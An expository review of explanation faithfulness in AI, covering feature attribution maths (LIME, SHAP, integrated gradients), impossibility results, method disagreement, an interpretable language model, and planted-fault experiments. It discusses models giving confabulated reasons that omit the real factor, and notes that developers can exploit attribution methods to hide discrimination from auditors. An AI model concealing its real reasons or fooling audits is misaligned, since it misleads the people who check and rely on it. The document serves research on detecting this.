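# Checking whether an AI model's stated reasons match its actual reasoning

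## What it means for a stated reason to match a model's reasoning

Explainable AI is the study of why an AI system produced a particular output and how to explain that to people. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. The list was accurate because those rules were the program. Modern systems instead learn a very large set of numbers from data. They have no written rules to list, so an explanation has to come from somewhere else and may be wrong.

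Explainability research has changed along with the systems it studies. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) classified the 144 proceedings papers of TrustNLP, a yearly workshop on trustworthy language technology. They counted five papers on explainability in 2021, two in 2025 and thirteen in 2026. The early papers mostly added explanations to finished models, while the recent increase comes from attempts to study models' internal workings.

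### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide on loans. The model rejects a woman's application, and the bank's letter gives too much existing debt as the reason. An analyst reruns the application with her debt set to zero, and the model still rejects it. He then restores the debt and changes only her postcode, and the model approves the loan. The refusal depended on her postcode, although the letter gave debt as the reason.

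The *model* is a mathematical function whose internal settings were set by training on past loans. Its *input* is the application in numerical form. The calculation runs through a series of *layers*, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The list of numbers at one layer is an *activation*. When the input is text, each layer has one such list for every position in the text. The analyst made an *intervention*, a deliberate change to test whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. His altered application is a *counterfactual*, a version of the input that differs in one chosen respect.

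The bank might instead use a *language model*, which learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next and writes by repeating that prediction. Given the application, the model could write three paragraphs about the applicant's income and debts, followed by the word "refuse". Those paragraphs are its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that precedes the final answer. If the postcode determines the decision but the paragraphs never mention it, the postcode is an *unverbalized factor*. The claim that debt was the reason is then a *confabulation*, a fluent but false claim in an explanation, which requires no intent to deceive.

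In the United States, creditors who turn someone down must by law state the principal reasons, and official guidance requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). This is partly to discourage discrimination. If creditors could give any believable reason, they could cite debt when they had actually rejected someone for a characteristic the law protects.

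### Three things that go by the name of explanation

The sentence about debt could have reached the letter by three quite different routes.

Software outside the model may have produced the stated reason. In *feature attribution*, a program runs the model on many altered copies of the input and scores how much each item contributed to the result. Other programs fit a small, simple model that imitates the large one on similar inputs, and offer the small model as a summary. Both are *post-hoc explanations*, which are produced after the model has given its output. They describe how the output changes when the input changes, but not how the model gets from one to the other.

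A stated reason may also come from the model itself. A *self-explanation* is a model's account, in words, of why it gave an answer. It reads like a description of the model's internal process, but Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that it is one in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They think a model composes the explanation by the same process that gave the answer, with no access to information about that process. They add that asking for an explanation can itself affect the answer. A chain of thought is slightly different because it comes before the answer. The model uses that text as input when computing its answer, so the text may influence the result, though experiments are needed to determine how much.

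The last route is *mechanistic interpretability*, research that explains an output by identifying the internal parts and steps that compute it. For the refused loan, the explanation might be that activations in an early layer track the neighbourhood's past default rate, and a later layer lowers the score when that rate is high. This describes the computation itself, but it requires expertise and access to the model's internals, and the result can be of little use outside the laboratory. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) complain in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a developer investigating a failure needs something more legible than "layers 7 and 9 interact together".

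### What people want explanations for

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists five purposes for explanations: winning acceptance for a system, justifying individual decisions, exposing faulty reasoning, improving the model, and long-term learning. A persuasive explanation wins acceptance whether or not it is true. The other four purposes depend on the explanation being true, but they differ in how accurate it must be and what it must be accurate about.

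An unfaithful explanation does the least harm in debugging. A developer who suspects the postcode can remove it from the training data, retrain the model and look at the results, so a false lead wastes a few days of work. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems about right for the applicant but too strong for a developer, who can test the explanation by acting on it.

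An applicant who has been refused credit has only her own application and cannot rerun the model. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on the regulation of AI in the public sector, treats explanations as the source of the information people need to contest a decision. If the refusal letter wrongly blames debt, she may spend two years paying it off and then be refused again. She needs an explanation that is accurate about her own file and that she can act on. Shanklin and colleagues show that an explanation can be accurate without identifying the most useful change. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to a risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. One established attribution method splits the joint effect evenly, giving each factor 2 points, so a letter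 with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. The shares are calculated correctly, but correcting either factor in the pair would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either item on the letter.

Omissions matter especially in auditing. An auditor checking a model for discrimination or an undisclosed aim learns little from a list of reasons that all played some part if the list leaves out the one she is looking for. Unlike a developer debugging her own model, the audited company may also benefit if that reason stays hidden.

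To justify trust in a model, explanations must look worse when the model's reasons are worse. In Orgad and colleagues' example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a map of active pixels does not show. For scientific understanding, explanations must hold over many inputs and survive attempts to refute them, so a correct explanation of one refusal is only one data point.

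### Plausibility, faithfulness and degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the usual statement of an earlier distinction between *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it describes what produced the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. If a program learns to write explanations by imitating human ones, its explanations will be plausible, but nothing in its training makes them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind in this case, because the judge has no sign that it is wrong.

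Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful. People cannot judge this, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that people perform better with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

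Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it loses information and will deviate from the model's behavior on some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counterexample will therefore find one, and by 2020 many papers had used counterexamples to show that a particular method was not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive. They wanted criteria for when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful, either for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input, and they left the criteria for others to work out.

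Shanklin and colleagues suggest that this has proved hard because many explanations are too ambiguous to be judged accurate or inaccurate. In a version of the loan case where the debt or the postcode alone would be enough for a refusal, "debt" is a faithful reason if it means that the debt was enough, but not if it means that the refusal depended on the debt, since the postcode would have led to the same answer. Researchers use tests of both kinds, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the use of an explanation has to determine which claim it is taken to make. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the claim being tested is also stated.

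### Why every test is indirect

A model's developers can record every activation, which no psychologist can do with a brain, but the resulting numbers don't directly show the model's reasons. Sun (2026) explains in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that because researchers can't observe the decision process directly, they assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. These proxies rely on interventions or on a right answer known beforehand.

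An intervention tests an explanation by changing something and checking whether the model's answer changes as the explanation predicts. If a model says it turned down an applicant because of debt, lowering the debt should improve the applicant's chances. The change can be made to the input, the written reasoning or an activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the test is strong because it does not rely on the explanation and can refute it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) builds a general test on the same idea. An observer tries to predict the model's answer to a closely related question, once with the explanation of the original answer and once without. A faithful explanation should make the observer's predictions more accurate.

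The weak point is the step from changed outputs back to reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions beneath the tests of their day, and did not vouch for them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Yet two banks' models could refuse exactly the same people, one from a table of postcodes and the other from an estimate of local incomes.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a language model's output, and that the same input can give different outputs on different runs.
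- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. The credit history that counts only alongside heavy borrowing is a plain exception.

Deletion is also difficult to use with language models because they may still label a review as positive or negative after every word of sentiment has been removed, and an unnatural input may itself trigger behaviour such as a refusal to answer. Careful experimenters therefore repeat their runs and include harmless changes for comparison.

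Alternatively, researchers can set up a test in which they know the right answer. They can train a chosen flaw, called a *planted fault*, into a model and check whether an explanation reveals it. They can also train in traits that aren't flaws, such as preferences. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person chose between items of one kind, such as condos or refrigerators, based on five attributes with randomly drawn weights. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights, and the models couldn't infer the weights from common sense, since the condo buyer was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then asked the models, in fresh conversations, how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The answers correlated with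 the weights behind the models' actual choices at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and roughly zero. Training the models to report the weights accurately for half the people raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75.

This result counts against the view that a model's account of itself has no connection to its decisions. The models' reports are still far from reliable, though, and Plunkett and colleagues do not claim to know that introspection is the cause of their accuracy. The models had absorbed the planted weights imperfectly, so the researchers had to check the reports against weights estimated from 5,000 further choices by each model. A planted preference may also be easier or harder to report than one a model picked up in ordinary training. The researchers have some evidence on this point, because training in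 accurate reporting also improved the models' reports of preferences nobody had planted.

### The comparison with people

Psychologists found the same problem in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet no one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewers raised it. In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent, among other things. Across eight such cues, the word pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall the word pairs, but gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide" for their answers.

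Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, using theories they share with everyone else, rather than by consulting a memory of the process. The best evidence for this is that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment made much the same mistakes as the participants. People's reports will therefore sometimes be correct, when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

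The findings are narrower than their reputation suggests. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the studies could not show that people are never accurate. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study concerns the causes of a decision, while introspection properly concerns the process of deciding. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found much more accurate self-reports. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films, then reported how much each of nine attributes had counted. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate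 than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they had some inside knowledge.

The parallel with language models is strongest for the source of the mistakes. A model trained on human writing has learned the same shared theories of what causes what, and nobody needs access to a bank's model to guess "too much debt". The observer test also applies. If a system with no access to the decision produces the same explanation, the explanation is no evidence of self-knowledge, even if it is accurate. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws a similar line between two self-reports. It classes one as mimicry of how humans describe themselves and the other as a lightweight kind of introspection, because the model reasoned from text it had just written to a conclusion about its own temperature, a setting that affects the style of its output.

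The comparison is limited because researchers can run experiments on a model that Nisbett and Wilson could not run on their shoppers. They can repeat the same choice thousands of times, changing the order of the options and leaving the model no memory of earlier trials, and can alter its activations as it runs. A chain of thought also comes before the model's answer and can change it, whereas the shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, too late to affect the choice.

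## Feature attribution methods and what proofs show about them

Anyone who can rerun a model on altered inputs can calculate an explanation without asking the model for one. The most common way to do this is feature attribution, which scores each item in the input, such as the debt on a loan application. These items are called *features*. Because the methods have exact definitions, mathematicians can prove what the scores reveal for whole classes of models.

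### How four methods assign scores

In this section, f is the model, x is the input to explain and f(x) is the output, for example a credit score. Several methods also need a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a row of zeros, an average applicant or a black image.

LIME, which dates from 2016, fits a simple model around one input. The program makes many altered copies of the application and runs f on each. It gives each copy z a weight π(z), which is larger the closer the copy is to the original. Then it looks for the simple model g, usually a weighted sum of the features, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

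Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), summed over all copies z

The first part is g's squared error in imitating f. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps g short enough to read. Each feature's score is its weight in g. The user has to choose how to alter the copies and how fast π falls with distance, and different choices give different scores.

SHAP, from 2017, uses *Shapley values*, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players and the output is the winnings. Let v(S) be the output to expect when only the features in the set S are known. Reveal the features one at a time, in some order, and note how much each one changes v. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With n features in total, the value for feature j is

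φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S without j

where |S| is the number of features in S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before j. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list the properties that make the formula attractive. The scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The drawback is cost. Twenty features form more than a million sets, so programs work from a sample. One of them, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but with a choice of π that makes the fitted weights equal the Shapley values.

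The *gradient* is simpler. For each feature it is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed, written ∂f/∂x(j). It needs no baseline, but the program must have access to the model's internals. *Integrated gradients*, also from 2017, add up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IG(j) = (x(j) − x′(j)) × ∫ ∂f/∂x(j) at the point x′ + t(x − x′) dt, for t from 0 to 1

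In practice a program averages the gradient at a few dozen points on the line. These scores also add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

### One function, several correct answers

For example, a model with two features might compute f(a, b) = a × b². Its output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

For the gradient, ∂f/∂a = b² = 1 and ∂f/∂b = 2ab = 2, so the scores are (1, 2).

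Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which a and b can be added. If a comes first, it adds nothing, because f(0, 0) and f(1, 0) are both 0, and b then adds 1. If b comes first, it adds nothing and a then adds 1. Each feature's average is 1/2.

Integrated gradients follows the line from the baseline to the input, where both features equal t. The gradient for a is t², whose integral from 0 to 1 is 1/3. The gradient for b is 2t², whose integral is 2/3.

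| Calculation | Score for a | Score for b | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | Change in output per unit of a very small change in one feature |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | Average share of the rise when features switch on one at a time |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | Share of the rise when both features grow together |
| Removing one feature | 1 | 1 | Fall in output when one feature goes to zero and the other stays |

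All four rows are correct. The gradient shows which small improvement would help most, and it favours b. The Shapley calculation uses only inputs where b is 0 or 1, and b² equals b for both values, so the square doesn't affect the scores. The square does affect integrated gradients, which also use the values in between. Neither Shapley scores nor integrated gradients predict the effect of removing a feature, since removing either one reduces the output to zero.

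LIME can give several of these answers, depending on its settings. If it makes its copies only by switching features on and off, and weights all four combinations equally, the scores are (1/2, 1/2). Halving a copy's weight for each feature switched off changes the scores to (2/3, 2/3). If the copies are instead tiny variations on (1, 1), the scores approach the gradient's (1, 2). A report that b "contributed twice as much as a" is therefore true or false depending on a choice that the report may not mention. Numerical scores can thus have the same ambiguity that Shanklin and colleagues found in stated reasons.

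### When two features always move together

A second example concerns what "known" means in v(S). Suppose the model is f = x1, which ignores x2, but x2 always equals x1 in the data. Suppose also that both features average 0 and the input is (1, 1).

One way to compute v(S) is to intervene, which means fixing the features in S at their actual values and filling in the others with values drawn at random from the data, even if the combination never occurs. Fixing x2 alone then has no effect on x1, so v(x2) = 0, while v(x1) = 1. Feature x1 adds 1 and x2 adds 0 whatever the order, so the scores are (1, 0).

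The other way is to condition on the data. Popoola and Sheppard define v(S) this way, as the average output over the cases where the features in S have these values. In every case where x2 is 1, x1 is also 1, so v(x2) = 1. Whichever feature is added first raises v to 1, and the second adds nothing. The scores are therefore (1/2, 1/2), although the model never uses x2.

Let x1 be the applicant's postcode and x2 her ethnic group, in a city so segregated that one determines the other. The postcode is then a *proxy*, a permitted feature that carries the information of a forbidden one. Intervening gives the ethnic group a score of zero. This is faithful to the computation, which doesn't use ethnicity, but an auditor who takes the zero to mean that the model is fair has missed that it refuses exactly the applicants it would refuse if it used ethnicity. Conditioning reveals the association, but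 it would give the same scores for a model that used ethnicity directly or one that averaged the two features, because all three models behave identically on every real applicant. Conditioning can also give a nonzero score to a feature that is not among the model's inputs, which is useful when a bank deletes ethnicity from its records and keeps the postcode.

Intervening gives zero only by running the model on people who do not exist, such as residents of one district assigned the ethnic group of another. Training did not constrain the model's outputs for such people, and a dishonest developer can exploit this to make LIME and SHAP hide discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard conclude more generally that, without assumptions about causes, observational data cannot show whether a model reasons in the same way about different groups.

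Retraining can also change which features a model relies on. When two features carry the same information, chance may decide which one the model uses, so a faithful ranking may put x1 first for one model and x2 first for its equally accurate successor. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are collinear, meaning that some are fixed or nearly fixed combinations of others, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They checked the mathematics by computer, in 305 theorems. They propose averaging SHAP scores over many trained models, which makes the ranking more stable. For a pair like x1 and x2, the average approaches a tie. A tie sensibly describes what the data support, but one particular model refused the applicant, and the average may be wrong about how that model used the features in her file.

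### The impossibility theorem

Even a careful user who knows how the scores are defined may do no better than guessing when she draws conclusions from them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved this for a large group of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*.

The theorem assumes that the method is *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output (or average output) for the baseline. It also assumes that the method is *linear*, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score comes only from its own function. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy. The user sees the scores and applies a rule to them to answer a yes-or-no question about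 the model's behaviour, such as whether slightly more income would raise this applicant's credit score. The rule has a lowest chance of answering "yes" over all models where "yes" is right, and a lowest chance of answering "no" over all models where "no" is right. The theorem is that these two chances add up to at most 1, a total that a coin flip also achieves.

A single feature is enough to show why. Let income run from 0, the baseline, to 1, the applicant's actual income, and compare two models:

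- Model A's output equals income, so it rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- Model B's output is 1.5 times income until income reaches 0.8, where the output is 1.2. From there it falls by 0.1 for every further 0.1 of income, so it is back to 1 at the applicant's income and still falling.

Both models' outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. A complete method's scores must add up to that difference, and income is the only feature, so it scores exactly 1 in both models. Yet a small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B. A rule based only on the score outputs "more income helps" with the same probability p for both models, so it is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p.

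Linearity extends the argument to many features, because one can change the function for income without changing the other features' scores. Richness guarantees that the changed model is among the possible models. If the baseline is a whole population, the change must also leave the population's average output unchanged, which a second change elsewhere in the function can ensure.

The same trick can hide a feature completely. If the output rises with income and then returns to its starting value exactly at the applicant's income, income scores zero, even though a slight change in income would alter the output sharply. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to the auditor's search for *spurious features*, which a model should not rely on, and to the refused applicant's need for *recourse*, advice on what to change to get a different decision.

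The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP usually misleads. If the output of every model a bank might have trained rises steadily with income, a positive score for income means that more income helps. But the user has to know this about the model beforehand, and she cannot learn it from the scores.

Two options remain. The first is the plain gradient, which the theorem does not cover because it is not complete. The gradient separates the two models, since at the applicant's income it is 1 for A and −1 for B, but it is reliable only very close to the input. Under model B, a slightly lower income raises the output, but an income of 0.5 lowers it to 0.75. The second option is to run the model on the changes of interest, as the analyst did when he changed the postcode on the refused application. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend settling on a concrete question first,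 after which repeated runs of the model can outperform many elaborate attribution methods. The number of runs needed grows quickly if the question concerns many features in combination.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a result that does not depend on models with such convenient bends, which might be rare. It shows that when a group of features is correlated, scores for separate features fail even for extremely simple functions, while scores for whole groups of features can succeed. In the example with x1 and x2, a group score would credit the pair without dividing the credit between them. This avoids a false statement, but an auditor may need to know how the credit is divided.

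### How often the methods disagree in practice

While the theorem covers what could go wrong with some model, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured what happens with ordinary models in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all thought that raw scores couldn't be compared across methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

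The researchers based several measures on these complaints. *Feature agreement* is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it ranks the same in both, and *signed rank agreement* also requires the same direction of effect. They compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

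One experiment used a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, to predict whether a defendant counted as high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of attribution methods, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated on multiple defendants. Feature agreement, the fraction of top features that two methods share, looked better, but the lists held five of the seven features, and two random lists of that length would share 71% on average. Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features, and at least as strong for neural networks as for simpler models. On news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement, the fraction of top features that two methods put in the same position, was below 0.1 among the top 11 words for most pairs.

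For images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both score whole patches of a picture, ranked the patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, produced rankings with almost no correlation (0.001).

Some of this disagreement is expected. On the defendant data, the gradient consistently disagreed with integrated gradients, but the two also disagree for a × b², where both are right. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, which amounts to integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and only one point on the line. Low agreement therefore does not show that any particular method is unfaithful, but it does show that the choice of method partly determines the answer, even when the analyst has no reason for that choice.

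Many analysts seem to have no good reason for choosing one explanation over another. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same defendant. In 68% of responses, participants judged that the two mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule to resolve the conflict, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

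*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, with an adjustable setting for how much. This would spare analysts some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients both give income a score of 1 in models A and B, and neither method reveals that one of the models penalizes a raise.

### Building the explanation into the model

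Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not depend on post-hoc explanations at all. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, she pointed out that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, and she objected that the person relying on it cannot tell where. She recommended *inherently interpretable* models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or scores that add up a few points. She also argued that using such models does not usually reduce accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features. Many different models tend to fit such data about equally well, and a simple one is likely among them. Her best-known example is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as well as the commercial COMPAS score.

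The usual reply is that complex models are often more accurate, which Krishna and colleagues give as the reason for the interest in post-hoc methods. The two positions mostly concern different data, so they conflict less than they seem to. Rudin's case is strong for a loan application with 20 entries, and a bank that uses an opaque model there ought to show what it gains. Her case is weaker for images and text, because a single pixel or letter means almost nothing and no short list of rules can write an essay. The open question was whether anyone could build some of the explanation into a large language model without ruining it.

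*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by the company Guide Labs and sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. *Agreement* means that the scores predict how an intervention will change the output, to within a stated tolerance. The gradient fails this condition for removing b from a × b² when a and b are both 1, because it predicts that the output will fall by 2 and the output falls by 1. *Validity* means that training prepared the model for the interventions being used. Replacing a word with zeros fails this condition in most language models, because they were not trained on such inputs and their response may have nothing to do with the word's role. Both conditions apply to a specified family of interventions, so an attribution can be faithful for removing words but not for small changes.

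Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion internal settings and learns by filling in words that the trainers have hidden behind a mask. The mask therefore acquires a learned meaning, "no information here", which makes it a valid baseline. Just before the model chooses a word, its activation h passes through an extra module that rebuilds it as a sum:

h = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

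The labels come from a library of 33,732 concepts, which an automated system drew up and used to annotate the training text. The final step from h to the score of each possible word is a weighted sum, so each concept's contribution to that score can be calculated exactly. Removing a concept's term from the sum changes the score by exactly that contribution, so for this kind of intervention the calculated contribution and the actual effect agree by construction.

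Making Steerling-8B interpretable reduced its capability moderately. It averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, while six openly available models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3% after using 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. It beat the two weakest and trailed the other four by 8 to 16 points. Because the amount of training differed, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. In a better test, Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computation. They found a small penalty that stayed constant as the models grew, while their measures of interpretability improved. However, the concept library took up most of the parameters in the smallest models with the module, which put those models at an artificial disadvantage and makes the trend look better than it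 otherwise would.

There is also direct evidence of a trade-off between relying on concepts and performing well. The sum includes a remainder that no concept explains. The researchers tried removing it so that every prediction would depend entirely on concepts, but this weakened the model so much that they kept the remainder. In the finished model, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. The share a person can read is smaller, because that figure includes unlabelled concepts, which have no agreed meaning and outnumber the labelled ones three to one.

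A label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that secretly encodes gender too. The concept's number would correctly predict the effect of changing it, but the name would still mislead an auditor. To test the labels, they showed people the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. People judged that the words formed a recognizable concept in 55% of responses and that they were incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, the automatic labels scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, against 3.50 for human-written labels.

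The project also shows why validity matters. After the main training run, the researchers tried to steer the model by adding the numbers that represent a concept to its activations. About a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strong the intervention. The researchers concluded that this happened because training had not included such interventions. They then added training with injected concepts, and the concepts' average presence in the generated text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, as rated by a language model on a scale from 0 to 2.

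Steerling-8B's scores for input words are less well justified than its concept scores. Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the change in output when the mask replaces it, but they compute integrated gradients from the mask to the word. The change in output and the integrated gradients score can differ whenever features interact, as a × b² shows. Integrated gradients also uses points between the mask and the word, which are blends of the two that don't occur in training. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies with a trained baseline, because the method is still complete and linear. Masking the word and rerunning the model would avoid all three problems, but it would require one run per word.

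Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The concept module comes at the end, after a conventional network has done most of the computation. If such a model refused a loan, people could see exactly how much a concept like "neighbourhood risk" had pushed it towards the word "refuse". But it would be as hard as in any other language model to see how the network got from the application to that concept.

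## Experiments with planted faults: can explanations find a bug?

Proofs about attribution methods cover whole classes of models, including many unlike those used in practice. To learn how explanations perform on ordinary models, researchers can plant a fault in one. For example, they might paste a hospital's tag onto every X-ray of a young child, train a network to estimate age, and confirm that the same tag on a teenager's X-ray makes the network answer "young child". A faithful explanation of that answer should point to the tag. Researchers can also destroy what a network has learned and check that its explanations degrade too.

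### Early successes

The best-known planted fault comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The team built the bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice the fault, though retellings sometimes present it as a discovery.

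Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of the classifier's predictions, including mistakes on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's highlights for the same pictures, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without highlights, so a second look may account for some of the gain. The calculation behind the highlights is also unreliable, because LIME "removed" a patch of the picture by painting it in its average colour. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that snow painted this way still looks like snow.

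Another experiment in the same paper is closer to everyday debugging. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones was right on 94% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of web pages about the same subjects, because it had learned from features such as message headers and authors' names. Ribeiro and his co-authors showed LIME's top words to crowd workers with no training in machine learning, who marked the words that seemed irrelevant. The team deleted those words and retrained the classifier, then repeated the process twice with different workers. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work in total for each final classifier, and the final classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes this as a general way to score explanations by how much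 they help people improve a model.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault that nobody had planted. Their attribution method passes the output score back through the model layer by layer and divides it among the pixels. They displayed the result as a *heat map*, with the highest-scoring pixels brightest. They applied the method to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The classifier recognized horses very well, but about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small source tag in the lower left corner, and the heat maps were brightest over the tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the PASCAL competition's organizers and participants had overlooked the tags for years.

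The team then tested the lead by editing images. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less confident that the image showed a horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same photographs gave virtually the same output with and without the tag. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a similar case in which a standard image network used watermarks in Chinese characters to recognize cartons.

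Such cases prove that an explanation can expose a real fault, but not how often this happens, because nobody has a list of the faults that heat maps failed to expose.

### Scrambling the network

A heat map can look convincing even when it doesn't depend on the model. An edge detector, a fixed filter that traces the outlines in any photograph, uses no model, yet it produces pictures much like those of some attribution methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed two tests.

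In the weight test, the researchers replaced a trained image network's learned settings with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until every layer was random. After each step they recomputed the heat map for the same photograph. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, though it was no more accurate than chance on new pictures. A method whose maps stay the same through these changes cannot be explaining what the network learned.

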